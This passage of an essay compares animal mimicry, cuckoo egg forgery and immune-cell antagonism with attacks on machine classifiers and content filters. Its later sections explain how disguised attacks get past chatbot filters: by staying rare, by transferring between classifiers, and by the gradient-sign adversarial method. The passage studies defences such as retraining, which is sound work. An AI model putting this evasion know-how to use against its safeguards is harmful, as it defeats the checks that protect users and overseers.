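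The two results may not conflict, because birds in a forest see many other insects between one swallowtail and the next, while lizards in a terrarium see few. Robinson and colleagues also mention that in Illinois, where pipevine swallowtails are abundant, some birds avoided the mimics even while the swallowtails were absent. Birds may remember a lesson longer when it is more frequent or more unpleasant. A predation experiment described in Australian Geographic's *Colour or camouflage?* likewise found that, where warning colours were common, predators avoided the typical warning pattern but not an unusual one. Where camouflaged prey was abundant, camouflage worked less well, probably because predators had learned how to find the prey.

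### Tasting before deciding

A bird that cannot trust the signal can take the insect in its bill, taste it, and drop it if it is bitter, instead of attacking or leaving. This second inspection takes little effort, and its value depends on how common mimics are.

Suppose mimics look exactly like the model species and make up a share *m* of the insects. Without tasting, the bird can either leave them all and gain nothing, or eat them all and gain *mb* − (1 − *m*)*c* per insect. If a quick taste does no harm and always gives the right answer, the bird eats only the mimics and gains *mb*. When *c* = *b*, tasting improves on the better of the first two options by *b* times *m* or 1 − *m*, whichever is smaller. The improvement is greatest at *m* = 0.5, where it is half a meal per insect. It is close to zero when nearly all the insects are mimics or nearly all are models, because the bird already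 knows what to do. When *c* = 10*b*, tasting helps most when ten in every eleven insects are mimics.

He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022) tested whether birds taste and reject prey most often when an intermediate share of it is harmless, in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*. They worked in twelve public parks, six in Nanning in southern China and six in Kyoto in Japan. They tied mealworms to coloured plastic squares and injected some with bitter quinine and the rest with water. The squares did not indicate which mealworms were bitter. Each park in a city had a different share of harmless mealworms, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. They counted a mealworm as tasted and rejected if a bird had attacked it but only partly eaten it.

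In both cities, birds rejected the most mealworms when 40 or 60 per cent were harmless. But this peak could arise even if birds taste everything they attack and always reject the bitter ones. Birds learn to leave mealworms alone when nearly all are bitter, and they find few to reject when nearly all are harmless. The share of attacked mealworms that birds rejected is therefore more informative than the number. In Nanning, this share was highest when every mealworm was bitter and lowest when none was. It peaked in the middle only in Kyoto.

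In Kyoto, each proportion of harmless mealworms was tested in only one park, so some of the pattern may come from differences between the parks. Every park also had a second group of mealworms, on squares of another colour, that were always harmless, and the rate at which birds rejected these also differed significantly between the Kyoto parks. The experiment shows that birds use taste to sort prey when appearance is no help, but it gives weaker evidence that they taste more carefully as the signal becomes less reliable.

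### Mimics without a model species

Many mimics live where their model species is absent, although under the simple rule they should have no protection there. *Mimics without models* (Pfennig and Mullen, 2010) reports that the scarlet kingsnake's range extends about 650 kilometres beyond that of its model, the eastern coral snake, and that 60 per cent of the kingsnake's range lies outside the coral snake's. In the paper's informal survey of butterfly and snake mimicry in the United States and Canada, the mimic's range extended beyond the model's in 10 of 12 cases.

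Several explanations keep the rule but apply it to another time or place. A bird may learn about coral snakes in one region and spend the summer in another. Caution can also be inherited. Turquoise-browed motmots and great kiskadees, two tropical birds, avoid sticks painted with red, yellow and black rings without learning to, and young striated herons avoid a venomous sea snake even if they come from populations that never meet it. Inherited caution makes sense when a single mistake can kill, because the predator has no chance to learn from it, but it takes generations to change.

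Mimics can lose their protection slowly, as the Sandhills of North Carolina show. Nobody has seen a coral snake there since 1960, but according to PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It’s Venomous*, the local kingsnakes have since become better mimics. The threshold rule may explain this. As coral snakes became rarer, predators would have attacked the poorest mimics first while still avoiding the best. If predators keep growing less cautious, the good mimics should eventually lose their protection too.

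Pfennig and Mullen also describe explanations in which the mimics have no protection. Kingsnakes may keep arriving from places where coral snakes live, or they may have spread beyond those places too recently for selection to have removed their rings.

Newer theory casts doubt on the idea that migrating predators explain how mimics survive where there is no model species. *Eco-evolutionary metapopulation dynamics of Batesian mimicry* (2025) uses equations that let population sizes and the mimic's appearance change together. Mimics without a model species persisted only under certain combinations of conditions, including little movement of predators between places. Earlier work, which treated population change and evolution separately, had predicted otherwise. Nobody has yet tested the new result against the movements of real predators.

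The simple rule also treats the numbers of animals and the similarity between them as fixed. In *Predator decision-making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems*, Sun and Ke (2026) combined the threshold rule with equations for population growth and let perceived similarity depend on how common each kind of prey is. In their model, predators attacked poor mimics less than appearance alone would suggest. Mimic populations were also larger and steadier when the resemblance was intermediate than when it was very close. Sun and Ke offer this as a reason why imperfect mimicry is so common. Unlike relaxed selection, this explanation concerns which populations last rather than which individuals do best.

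Protection can also depend on how much other prey is available. In the experiment by Lindström and colleagues, plentiful alternative prey helped imperfect mimics. The simulations in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* suggest that mimics then also do much less damage to the warning signal, because predators don't need to test whether it is true. Over a longer period, however, more food can support more predators. *The effect of predator population dynamics on Batesian mimicry complexes* (2022) includes this growth and finds that mimics can suffer as other prey increases. An experiment lasting days or weeks would miss this effect because the number of predators has no time to change.

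### Receivers that do not learn

Mimics lose protection as they become common only if receivers change in response to their mistakes. A bird changes by learning, and a population of predators changes over generations as the more successful ones leave more offspring. A classifier whose parameters and cut-off stay fixed does not change, so it responds to a given attack the same way however often the attack is repeated.

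Suppose a content filter receives 300 ordinary requests and 100 disguised attacks a day, that their scores overlap as much as those of the wasps and mimics did at *d* = 1, and that both kinds of error are equally harmful. Attacks on real systems are usually much rarer, as a later section discusses. The best cut-off lets through about 73 attacks and blocks about 16 ordinary requests. If attacks rise to 900 a day and the cut-off stays the same, about 650 get through. A new cut-off would reduce this to about 50 but would block about 220 of the 300 ordinary requests. Ordinary users therefore suffer when attacks become common, as wasps do when mimics become common.

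That calculation assumes the attacks vary. Identical copies of an attack get identical scores if the filter uses no randomness and judges each request separately, so either all of them get through or none do. Attackers have good reason to copy attacks that work, and this copying can raise the average success rate as attacks become more common, which is the opposite of what happens to hoverflies.

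Retraining restores frequency dependence, but with a delay. For example, an attack might succeed ten times on the first day and twice as often each day after that. If the developers notice it after a thousand successes, they will do so on the seventh day. By then a fix that takes one more day will come after about 2,550 successes, and one that takes a week will come after about 164,000. An attacker who uses the same disguise only a few times a month may never be noticed, so rarity can protect an attack as it protects a mimic, provided that someone is tracking how often attacks occur.

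The developers also have to know what changed. If attacks have only become more common, moving the cut-off is enough, but if attackers have found a new disguise, the classifier needs new examples. Both can happen at once, because other attackers copy a disguise that works.

A bird that eats a hoverfly learns at once that it was harmless. When a filter accepts an attack, its developers may not find out unless someone notices the harm and traces it back to the request. If it blocks an ordinary request, they may not find out unless the user complains. Developers can check a random sample of decisions by hand, but a rare attack will seldom appear in it. A second inspection of doubtful cases, like a bird tasting its prey, would catch some attacks and provide correctly labelled examples for retraining. It would miss attacks that the filter classifies as ordinary requests with high confidence.

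A classifier retrained only on recent requests may also lose its ability to recognise an old attack that has become rare, and attackers can then bring it back. A similar loss may explain why the birds in Massachusetts attacked the mimics so soon after the swallowtails had gone. Keeping old attacks in the training data avoids this, but keeping them in their old proportions may make the classifier reject too many harmless requests, like a predator that still avoids ringed snakes decades after the last coral snake disappeared.

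Records from a deployed spam or fraud filter could show how closely the filter resembles a population of birds. The records would need to include the number of daily attempts for each kind of attack, how many got through, and the dates when developers updated the filter. If retraining causes frequency dependence, common attacks should stop working sooner than rare ones, and their success should fall abruptly at an update rather than gradually as they spread.

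## Cuckoo eggs: how deceived receivers defend themselves

A bird that raises cuckoos by mistake is both the receiver and the model species, because the cuckoo's egg copies the host's own egg. The host's eggs can change over generations, so the host is better able to defend itself than a flycatcher, which cannot change what wasps look like.

A female common cuckoo takes less than ten seconds to remove one egg from a nest and lay her own in its place. Her chick hatches first and pushes out the hosts' eggs and chicks, and the hosts then feed it for about five weeks. A host that accepts the egg therefore loses its whole brood, but one that tries to remove it may throw out one of its own eggs by mistake. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, gives evidence that rejection evolved because of cuckoos. Birds that cuckoos cannot use as hosts, because they nest in holes or feed their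 chicks on seeds, seldom reject odd eggs.

### When to throw out an egg

Rejecting pays only if cuckoos are common enough. Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996), in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism*, used signal detection theory to work out how common that is for reed warblers faced with a good forgery. They put the threshold at between 19 and 41 per cent of nests. Davies's later review gives the sums behind the lower figure, counted in surviving host eggs:

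| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Host accepts every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Host tries to reject | 3.64 | 1.75 |

A warbler that tries to reject picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time, and the cuckoo chick then destroys the brood. Otherwise it removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks half an egg of its own on average, which leaves 2.5 of its three, and 0.7 × 2.5 is 1.75. If no cuckoo has visited, the same warbler still makes a mistake 30 per cent of the time and loses 1.2 eggs when it does. With *p* as the share of nests that contain a cuckoo egg, rejecting pays when

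1.75*p* + 3.64(1 − *p*) > 4(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above 17 per cent. (Davies gets 19 because he rounds 3.64 down to 3.6.)

The threshold is very sensitive to recognition errors. If warblers picked the wrong egg only 10 per cent of the time and the other figures stayed the same, rejecting would be worthwhile above a threshold of about 5 per cent. A good forgery therefore helps the cuckoo by making the host's attempts at rejection both more likely to fail and less worthwhile.

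Cuckoos lay in about 6 per cent of British reed warbler nests, and the warblers accepted 97 per cent of well-matched artificial eggs. When researchers also put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected the egg in 56 per cent of cases. According to the calculations, warblers should always reject if a cuckoo has certainly laid, but cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it. The calculations also fit the behaviour loosely because cuckoos used 22 per cent of the nests at the study sites in 1985, which is above the lowest estimate of the rate at which warblers should start rejecting well-matched eggs.

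Warblers also seem to adjust their defences to the local risk over the years. At Wicken Fen, the share of nests with a cuckoo egg fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–97. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected badly matched artificial eggs fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies thinks this drop was too fast for genetic change.

The sight of an adult parasite is an easy warning for hosts to use, but harmless birds can cause false alarms. The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler, is a host of the cuckoo finch. Female cuckoo finches look like female bishops, which are not parasites. In *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, prinias rejected a foreign egg in 58 per cent of trials after seeing a dummy female cuckoo finch and in 63 per cent after a female bishop, but in only 39 per cent after a male bishop.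 Each group had only 16 to 18 pairs. Still, the prinias apparently treated both kinds of female as a threat, so the cuckoo finch gained nothing from the likeness.

To reject an egg, a host also needs something to compare it with. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* explains that great reed warblers can reject a badly matched egg even after researchers have replaced every egg in the nest, so they must have some memory or inborn idea of what their own eggs look like. The study's main finding is that inexperienced hosts accept foreign eggs and older ones refine their judgement during laying.

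### Egg signatures

In some host species, each female lays eggs of one colour and pattern all her life, and they look different from other females' eggs. Biologists call this pattern an egg signature. A female parasite also lays only one type of egg, so her eggs may match those in a few nests but will look wrong in most. Rare patterns are the safest, because parasites gain most by matching common ones, and this keeps the host population's eggs varied.

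In *Pattern recognition algorithm reveals how birds evolve individual egg pattern signatures*, Stoddard, Kilner and Town (2014) measured how recognisable the egg signatures of the common cuckoo's hosts are. Their software picks out small local features in a photograph of an egg and looks for the same features on other eggs. The hosts whose eggs cuckoos mimicked best had the most recognisable patterns, as expected if signatures are a defence. But the study compared different species, and it tested recognition by software, not by birds.

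In theory, a signature should be complex, consistent within a clutch and different from other females' signatures. Stoddard and colleagues found that a recognisable signature need not have all three properties. Dixit (2023), in *Repeatable randomness invariant properties and the design of biological signatures*, compares the problem to designing a password. Complexity makes forgery harder but may have drawbacks, and the owner must be able to recognise the result.

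In *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011) replaced one egg in the nests of three Zambian warbler species with an egg laid by another female of the same species, then waited three days to see whether the owners removed it. They described each egg by ten measurements of colour, brightness and pattern, adjusted to a bird's eyesight, and combined these into a single distance between any two eggs.

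Prinias had the most varied eggs, with an average distance of 0.65 between females, compared with 0.46 for the rattling cisticola and 0.38 for the red-faced cisticola. Prinias also seemed the least discriminating. A quarter of the eggs they rejected were within 0.47 of their own, compared with 0.37 and 0.28 for the other two species. Spottiswoode and Stevens conclude that varied eggs and sharp discrimination are alternative defences, and that a species good at one has less need of the other.

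Three species are too few to establish such a trade-off, and the measure of discrimination depends on which eggs the birds received. A bird from a species with varied eggs will tend to receive, and so reject, eggs that differ more from its own, even if its judgement is just as fine. For all three species, the measure is between 72 and 81 per cent of the average distance between different females' eggs, which suggests that it is partly another measure of variety. Spottiswoode and Stevens think their comparison is fair because they gave all three species harder choices than random swaps would have.

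Prinias also seem to ignore what looks like the best clue, the fine scribbles that their own eggs always have and cuckoo finch eggs lack. Researchers use the scribbles to tell the eggs apart, but according to the University of Cambridge, prinias apparently rely instead on the colour and pattern features that differ most between the two species' eggs. One guess is that a missing mark is hard to notice, as Bain and colleagues suggested for pigeons.

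### A nearly perfect forgery

The cuckoo finch is an imperfect mimic. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) asked whether signatures still work against a much better one, the African cuckoo, which lays in the nests of fork-tailed drongos. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and from plain to heavily blotched, and the cuckoo's eggs cover the same range. The researchers sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched. A statistical classifier that used colour and pattern correctly identified 65 per cent of cuckoo eggs and 67 per cent of drongo eggs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

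In 114 nests, the team replaced one drongo egg with another female's and watched for four days. It chose similar eggs where it could, because the drongos would have rejected nearly all randomly chosen ones. The drongos still rejected 76 of the eggs. The team then fitted a formula that predicts rejection from the difference in pattern, and applied it to 1,000 random pairings of real cuckoo and drongo eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens had made similar predictions for two of the species they studied.

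| Host | Parasite | Eggs swapped | Rejected | Predicted rejection of real parasite eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | Cuckoo finch | 125 | 50% | 49% |
| Red-faced cisticola | Cuckoo finch | 59 | 56% | 52% |
| Rattling cisticola | None at this site | 37 | 62% | – |
| Fork-tailed drongo | African cuckoo | 114 | 67% | 94% |

To check that the variety of the eggs explained the high rejection rate, Lund and colleagues calculated how often drongos would reject cuckoo eggs if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg. The predicted rate fell from 94 to 36 per cent.

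The drongos succeeded with the same kinds of egg that the statistical classifier could barely tell apart, but they had a different task. The classifier had to decide whether an egg was a cuckoo's or a drongo's, and almost no feature separates the two species' eggs. A drongo only has to decide whether an egg is her own. No single feature predicted rejection as well as the overall difference in pattern did, so the feature that reveals a cuckoo's egg probably varies from nest to nest.

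The 94 per cent rejection rate is a prediction based on only 28 cuckoo eggs and a formula that explains about 30 per cent of the variation in the drongos' responses. At that rate, a cuckoo that lays 20 eggs a year would have about 1.3 accepted. After losses to predators, she would raise one chick every four years, or two in a lifetime by Lund and colleagues' estimate. On average, only one of those would be a daughter, and not every daughter survives to breed, so the local cuckoos should be dying out. Yet they had laid in 17 per cent of the drongo nests. Lund and colleagues suggest that cuckoos may keep arriving from places with less discerning drongos. The predicted rejection rate may also be too high.

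In six of the 114 trials, drongos mistakenly threw out one of their own eggs, either instead of the foreign one or along with it.

### Do the forgers catch up?

If parasites' eggs evolve to look more like their hosts' eggs, hosts gain by evolving eggs that look less like the parasites', and the mimicry may never improve. Biologists call this chase-away evolution. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, looked for it in photographs of 414 prinia and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid between 1970 and 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, and prinias are more likely to reject an egg if its pattern differs in complexity from their own eggs' patterns. If chase-away evolution was occurring, both species should therefore have evolved more complex patterns.

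The team concluded that both species' egg patterns had become more complex, at similar rates. The cuckoo finch eggs did not become a detectably closer match, and a classifier that used complexity alone identified 72 per cent of the older eggs and 70 per cent of the recent ones. But the evidence for increased complexity is stronger for the cuckoo finch than for its host, the prinia. Read in the usual way, the published coefficients imply that cuckoo finch patterns became about 16 per cent more complex between the two periods and prinia patterns only about 6 per cent. The difference between those rates was not statistically significant, but this does not show that they were equal, and the prinia patterns may have changed more slowly than the cuckoo finch patterns.

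### Signals that are hard to copy

Harmful prey can also escape their mimics by evolving a signal that would do edible prey more harm than good if they copied it. Sherratt and Franks (2005), in *Do unprofitable prey evolve traits that profitable prey find difficult to exploit?*, propose this as one reason so many poisonous animals are brightly coloured. The usual explanation is that predators learn bright signals more easily.

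In their mathematical model, harmful and edible prey can each change their appearance, and predators respond in the best way to what they see. An early version appears in Franks's thesis, *Modelling the Evolution of Warning Signals and Mimicry with Individual-Based Simulations* (2005). To illustrate the argument with made-up numbers, suppose predators notice one in five camouflaged animals and every bright one. Harmful and edible prey look alike when camouflaged, and predators attack half of those they notice, so each animal's risk is 10 per cent. If harmful prey turn bright and predators learn to attack only 5 per cent of them, their risk halves. An edible animal that turns bright but copies them badly, so that predators attack it 60 per cent of the time, faces six times its previous risk. Edible prey benefit only if they copy closely, but evolution by small steps has to produce bad copies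 first.

Sherratt and Franks found that harmful prey sometimes evolved bright colours to escape their mimics, even when the bright form was easier to copy. Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt (2009), in *Warning signals evolve to disengage Batesian mimics*, then asked why harmful prey do not evolve a different camouflage instead, which would avoid both confusion with mimics and detection by predators. In their simulations many did, especially when appearance could vary in several ways at once. Bright signals evolved readily when there were more ways to stand out from the background than to match it, and the most harmful prey became the brightest. These results show what could evolve, but not that mimics drove the warning colours of any real animal.

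### Prey and neural networks that evolve together

*Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) describes a simulation in which both prey and receivers change. The prey use camouflage, so they copy a background instead of a model species, but the receivers are neural networks that keep learning.

The prey are 400 coloured disks. A small program of nested instructions, such as "spots" or "stripes", draws each one's texture. The predators are 40 neural networks, which start as slightly altered copies of one network that has already learned to find conspicuous disks. Each step works as follows:

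1. The computer places three random prey on part of a photograph, of gravel or fallen leaves for example.
2. Three random predators each guess where the most conspicuous prey is.
3. If the best guess falls inside a disk, that prey dies. The other two become the parents of its replacement, which combines parts of their programs with small random changes.
4. If the worst guess misses every disk, that predator may starve, depending on whether it has succeeded in at least 40 per cent of its last 20 hunts. An altered copy of a surviving predator replaces it.
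5. The three predators train further on the pictures they have seen, of which each keeps up to 500.

A typical run of 12,000 steps took a laptop about three and a half hours. On some sets of photographs the prey readily came to blend in, occasionally well enough to fool a person for a moment. To measure this, Reynolds gave each prey ten trials against the original network, which never changed, and counted its escapes. In two runs that differed only in their random numbers, the average number of escapes rose quickly for about 5,000 steps and then slowly. Prey did worse on photographs with large areas of a single colour, and some runs failed altogether.

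The predators' progress is much less clear, because Reynolds had no such fixed test for them. We can't tell from the prey's scores whether the later predators were better hunters or the prey had simply improved faster than they did. Reynolds suggests a set of fixed test pictures as future work. Running the simulation with predators that never learn would also help show how much the predators' learning adds to the camouflage. Reynolds picked most of the published pictures by hand, which he acknowledges as a weakness, and later automated most of the selection.

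Early versions of the predators also often defaulted to the centre of the picture, which is the average position of all prey and so never very far off. Reynolds dealt with this by keeping prey away from the centre, though he considers that a workaround.

### Features that attackers cannot afford to change

The theory of costly signals applies best to machine classifiers when the harmful part of an input has to keep working. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, the study of malicious PDF files mentioned earlier, supports this. Detectors in the study resisted realistic attacks better when their training took account of conserved features, which an attacker cannot change without disabling the malicious code.

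Requests to a chatbot have fewer such features, because an attacker can word the same request in many ways. Developers can add a hard-to-forge feature, such as the cryptographic signature that many email systems attach to messages. But a signature proves only where a message came from, and a spammer can sign spam sent from his own address.

### Different classifiers, different mistakes

Varied eggs protect drongos because an egg that fools one female will probably not fool the next. Varied classifiers would protect their users only if they made different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow found in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) that inputs altered to deceive one classifier often deceived others, including some that worked on quite different mathematical principles. Laan and de Polavieja's simulated bird patterns also usually fooled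 networks they had not evolved against.

Adding filters helps less the more their mistakes overlap. If five filters each miss 20 per cent of disguised attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, about one attack in 3,000 gets past all five. If they all miss the same attacks, one in five still gets through. Five filters in a row will also block more ordinary requests than one would.

Some developers have tried to vary a single classifier by adding randomness to its inputs or calculations. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine published defences, several of them random. Seven relied on making the attacker's calculations harder, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partly. Random versions of one network have much in common, so an attacker can look for a disguise that works on most of them. Different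 training data or different kinds of input would probably give more variety, but developers would have to measure how many attacks transfer between classifiers to confirm this.

### Private references

The closest counterpart to a drongo's memory of her own eggs is a system that compares each input with one person's record, such as a fingerprint lock or a bank's check for unusual spending. These systems must keep the record secret, because an attacker who learns what it contains can tailor a forgery to it. Drongos don't need secrecy, because a cuckoo can't change her egg to match the ones she sees in the nest.

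Even a secret record gives weak protection if the system compares it crudely. In *DeepMasterPrints* (2018), Bontrager and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design artificial fingerprints that each matched many people. The best matched over a fifth of the people in one test, at a setting meant to give one false match in a thousand comparisons. Phone sensors read only part of a finger, so they miss most of the signature, and partial prints from different people are much more alike than whole prints.

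Private references also show only whether something belongs to its supposed owner, which is what the drongo needs to know about an egg. They can help to detect a stolen account, but they are less useful for filtering content, because a harmful request may be typical of the person who sends it.

### Continual retraining

Retraining has the most direct support. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained a filter on variations of one example of each method for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The success rate of similar attacks fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar ones by more than 15. Unlike cuckoos and real attackers, however, the attackers in this test did not adapt to the new filter. A later section covers adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks themselves and train on them.

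When developers retrain a filter repeatedly, a steady success rate could mean that neither side has changed or that both have improved equally, which is the problem Reynolds left open. To find out, developers could keep old filters and attacks, then test new filters on old attacks and old filters on new attacks. If the new attacks get past the old filters more often than the old attacks did, the attackers have improved. Researchers could run half of this test on prinias by using egg collections to make replicas of cuckoo finch eggs from the 1980s and putting them in today's nests. They cannot run the other half, because no prinias from the 1980s are left to judge today's cuckoo finch eggs.

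## Immune cells and digit classifiers: deception by many small changes

A cuckoo's egg looks like a drongo's egg to people as well as to drongos, but an adversarial image need not look like anything except the picture it started from. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and an image network labelled the result a gibbon. The pattern changed the values in the picture by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. People see the same panda in both pictures, and even a magnified copy of the pattern looks like noise. Because there is no likeness to a gibbon to measure, an explanation has to start from how the network adds up its evidence.

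### How tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies the brightness *x* of each pixel by a weight *w* and adds the results to a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Suppose a positive score means "7" and a negative score means "3", and an attacker may change each pixel by at most *e*. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then adds *e* times the size of its weight, whatever the sign, so the total is

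shift = *e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

The attack changes no pixel by more than *e*, but the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If *e* is 5 per cent of the range from black to white, the attack moves the score as far as switching 39 average pixels fully between black and white.

The attacker must match the sign of each change to the sign of the corresponding weight. If the attacker brightened and darkened pixels at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical shift would equal the effect of only about 1.4 reversed pixels. Matched signs produce a larger shift than random ones by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of values, or nearly 400 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

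Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this simple kind to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits, and 99 per cent after they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it behaves enough like one, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error rises as each pixel brightens:

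change = *e* × sign(gradient)

This gradient-sign attack made one deeper network misclassify 89.4 per cent of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Training the network on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, as expected from the linear argument, because random changes mostly cancel. Training it on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

The attack can work even if the linear explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes along the path from an original image to its attacked version. The path crossed many separate linear pieces, whereas under the linear explanation the output should follow one straight line. The sum is therefore exact for the simplest classifier and only a rough guide for deep ones. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial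 Perturbations* (2023) also lists a rival explanation, that networks learn fragile but predictive features, which the next section covers.

### Antagonism in immune cells

A T cell, a white blood cell that responds to infection, also has to decide from a total. Its receptors bind to molecules called ligands on the surface of other cells. Many ligands come from the body itself, and the T cell should not react to those, but a few may come from a virus. The two kinds can be chemically very similar. To a first approximation, the T cell tells them apart by how long they stay bound, since the foreign ones stay longer. But it cannot time any single ligand, because only totals across its roughly 30,000 receptors, such as the number that are bound, affect its response.

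This makes the cell vulnerable to antagonism, in which ligands too weak to trigger a response stop it from responding to a stronger one. Experimenters have found antagonism in T cells, in mast cells (another kind of immune cell), and in the sense of smell. In mast cells, the weak ligands may tie up an enzyme that the strong ones need. Some researchers have proposed that HIV escapes T cells in this way, with mutated pieces of the virus acting as antagonists.

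A virus that did this would still carry its recognisable ligands undisguised, but the cell would miss them because of what the virus had added. Such a virus would therefore not be a mimic in the way a hoverfly is.

### The proofreading model

Rademaker, Bengio and François connected antagonism to the gradient-sign attack in *Attack and Defense in Cellular Decision-Making* (2019). They used adaptive proofreading, a family of equations that describes how a cell could judge ligands by quality, regardless of quantity.

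Once a ligand binds, its receptor goes through a chain of chemical steps, and starts again if the ligand leaves. The number of receptors that reach step *n* is proportional to *L* × *τ*ⁿ, where *L* is the number of ligands and *τ* is how long each stays bound. Ligands that stay bound twice as long put 16 times as many receptors at step four, but so would 16 times as many of the shorter-binding ligands.

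The cell corrects for quantity by using two steps of the chain. Receptors that reach an early step, *m*, switch off an enzyme that the final step, *N*, requires. More ligands therefore mean less enzyme, and the output becomes a ratio:

*T* = (*L*₁*τ*₁ᴺ + *L*₂*τ*₂ᴺ + …) / (*L*₁*τ*₁ᵐ + *L*₂*τ*₂ᵐ + …)

With only one kind of ligand, *L* cancels and the output depends on binding time alone. In a mixture, *L* does not cancel, because a weak ligand adds very little to the numerator and relatively more to the denominator.

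When *N* is 1 and *m* is 0, *T* is the average binding time. In one of the paper's examples, 100 foreign ligands have a binding time of 6 and 1,000 of the body's own ligands have a binding time of 0.1. Adding the body's own ligands lowers the average from 6 to 0.64. If the cell needs an average above 3 to respond, it stops responding, although all 100 foreign ligands are still there.

The table shows the formula's results for the same 100 foreign ligands and the same threshold. It lists each response as the binding time that a single kind of ligand would need to produce the same output.

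| *N* and *m* | Response after adding 1,000 ligands with binding time 0.1 | Fewest added ligands that can stop the response | Binding time of those ligands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.64 | 100 | Close to 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 5.16 | 800 | 1.5 |
| 4 and 2 | 5.99 | 4,800 | 2.1 |

Extra steps make the cell almost immune to very weak ligands. Silencing it then takes many more ligands that bind for much longer. Rademaker and colleagues found that the values 4 and 2 best matched measurements on T cells. With those values and 1,000 added ligands, the most harmful binding time is 2.9, just under the threshold of 3. In experiments, the strongest antagonists of T cells also bind for slightly less than the time that triggers a response.

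### The match with the gradient attack

Rademaker and colleagues attack the cell as one would attack a picture, treating each receptor as a pixel with two values, the rate at which a ligand binds and the time it stays bound. An empty receptor has zero for both, like a black pixel. For the version that averages binding times, the gradient-sign attack shortens every bound ligand's binding time. It also lowers the binding rate of ligands that stay longer than average and raises the rate of those that stay for less time. Each empty receptor gets a very weak ligand, with a binding rate and binding time both equal to *e*.

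Suppose that *L* receptors hold foreign ligands with a binding rate of 1 and a binding time of *τ*, and that *R* receptors are empty. After the attack, the response is

*T* = (*L*(*τ* − *e*) + *eR* × *e*) / (*L* + *eR*)

With 300 foreign ligands, 30,000 empty receptors, *τ* = 1 and *e* = 0.01, the response falls from 1 to 0.5. No value changes by more than 0.01, but there are so many weak ligands that together they count as much as the foreign ones. The faintly altered background pixels in an attacked digit have the same effect.

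The two attacks differ in two ways, however. The digit classifier adds its evidence, whereas the cell averages it, so weak ligands can only dilute the cell's response towards zero. The attacker of a digit classifier also has to change each of 784 pixels in the right direction, while the cell's receptors are interchangeable and a weak ligand does the same harm at any of them.

That second difference probably determines whether the attack can evolve. A virus needs only one suitable mutation, because it makes many copies of the altered molecule. A hoverfly would need hundreds of coordinated changes to its pattern, each of little use by itself, and they would have to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

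### A defence borrowed from the cell

Since proofreading suppresses weak contributions, Rademaker and colleagues tried suppressing faint pixels. Before classifying a digit, they replaced the brightness *x* of each pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, with

*x*⁵ / (*x*⁵ + 0.5⁵)

If an attack brightens a black background pixel to 0.2, the filter reduces it to 0.01. If the attack dims a white pixel in the digit from 1 to 0.8, the filtered value falls only from 0.97 to 0.91.

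They tested the filter on a network with four hidden units, trained to tell 3s from 7s. They blended a 7 into a 3 in small steps and recorded the network's score at each step. Without the filter, the score changed almost in a straight line, and an attack of 0.2 per pixel shifted the whole line so far that the network classified even the original 7 as a 3. With the filter, the score stayed nearly flat until about halfway and then switched, with or without the attack. The equations for the cell behaved the same way when *N* changed from 1 to 2 and *m* from 0 to 1.

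These results are curves for example digits. An error rate over a whole test set would better show how often the filter works and how many ordinary digits it causes the network to misread. Handwritten digits are also unusually favourable because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink. Photographs are full of intermediate shades, where the filter strengthens an attack. Brightening a pixel from 0.5 to 0.7 raises its filtered value from 0.5 to 0.84. Larger changes to the background also get through. A black pixel brightened to 0.4 has a filtered value of 0.25, about 24 times the filtered value of one brightened to 0.2.

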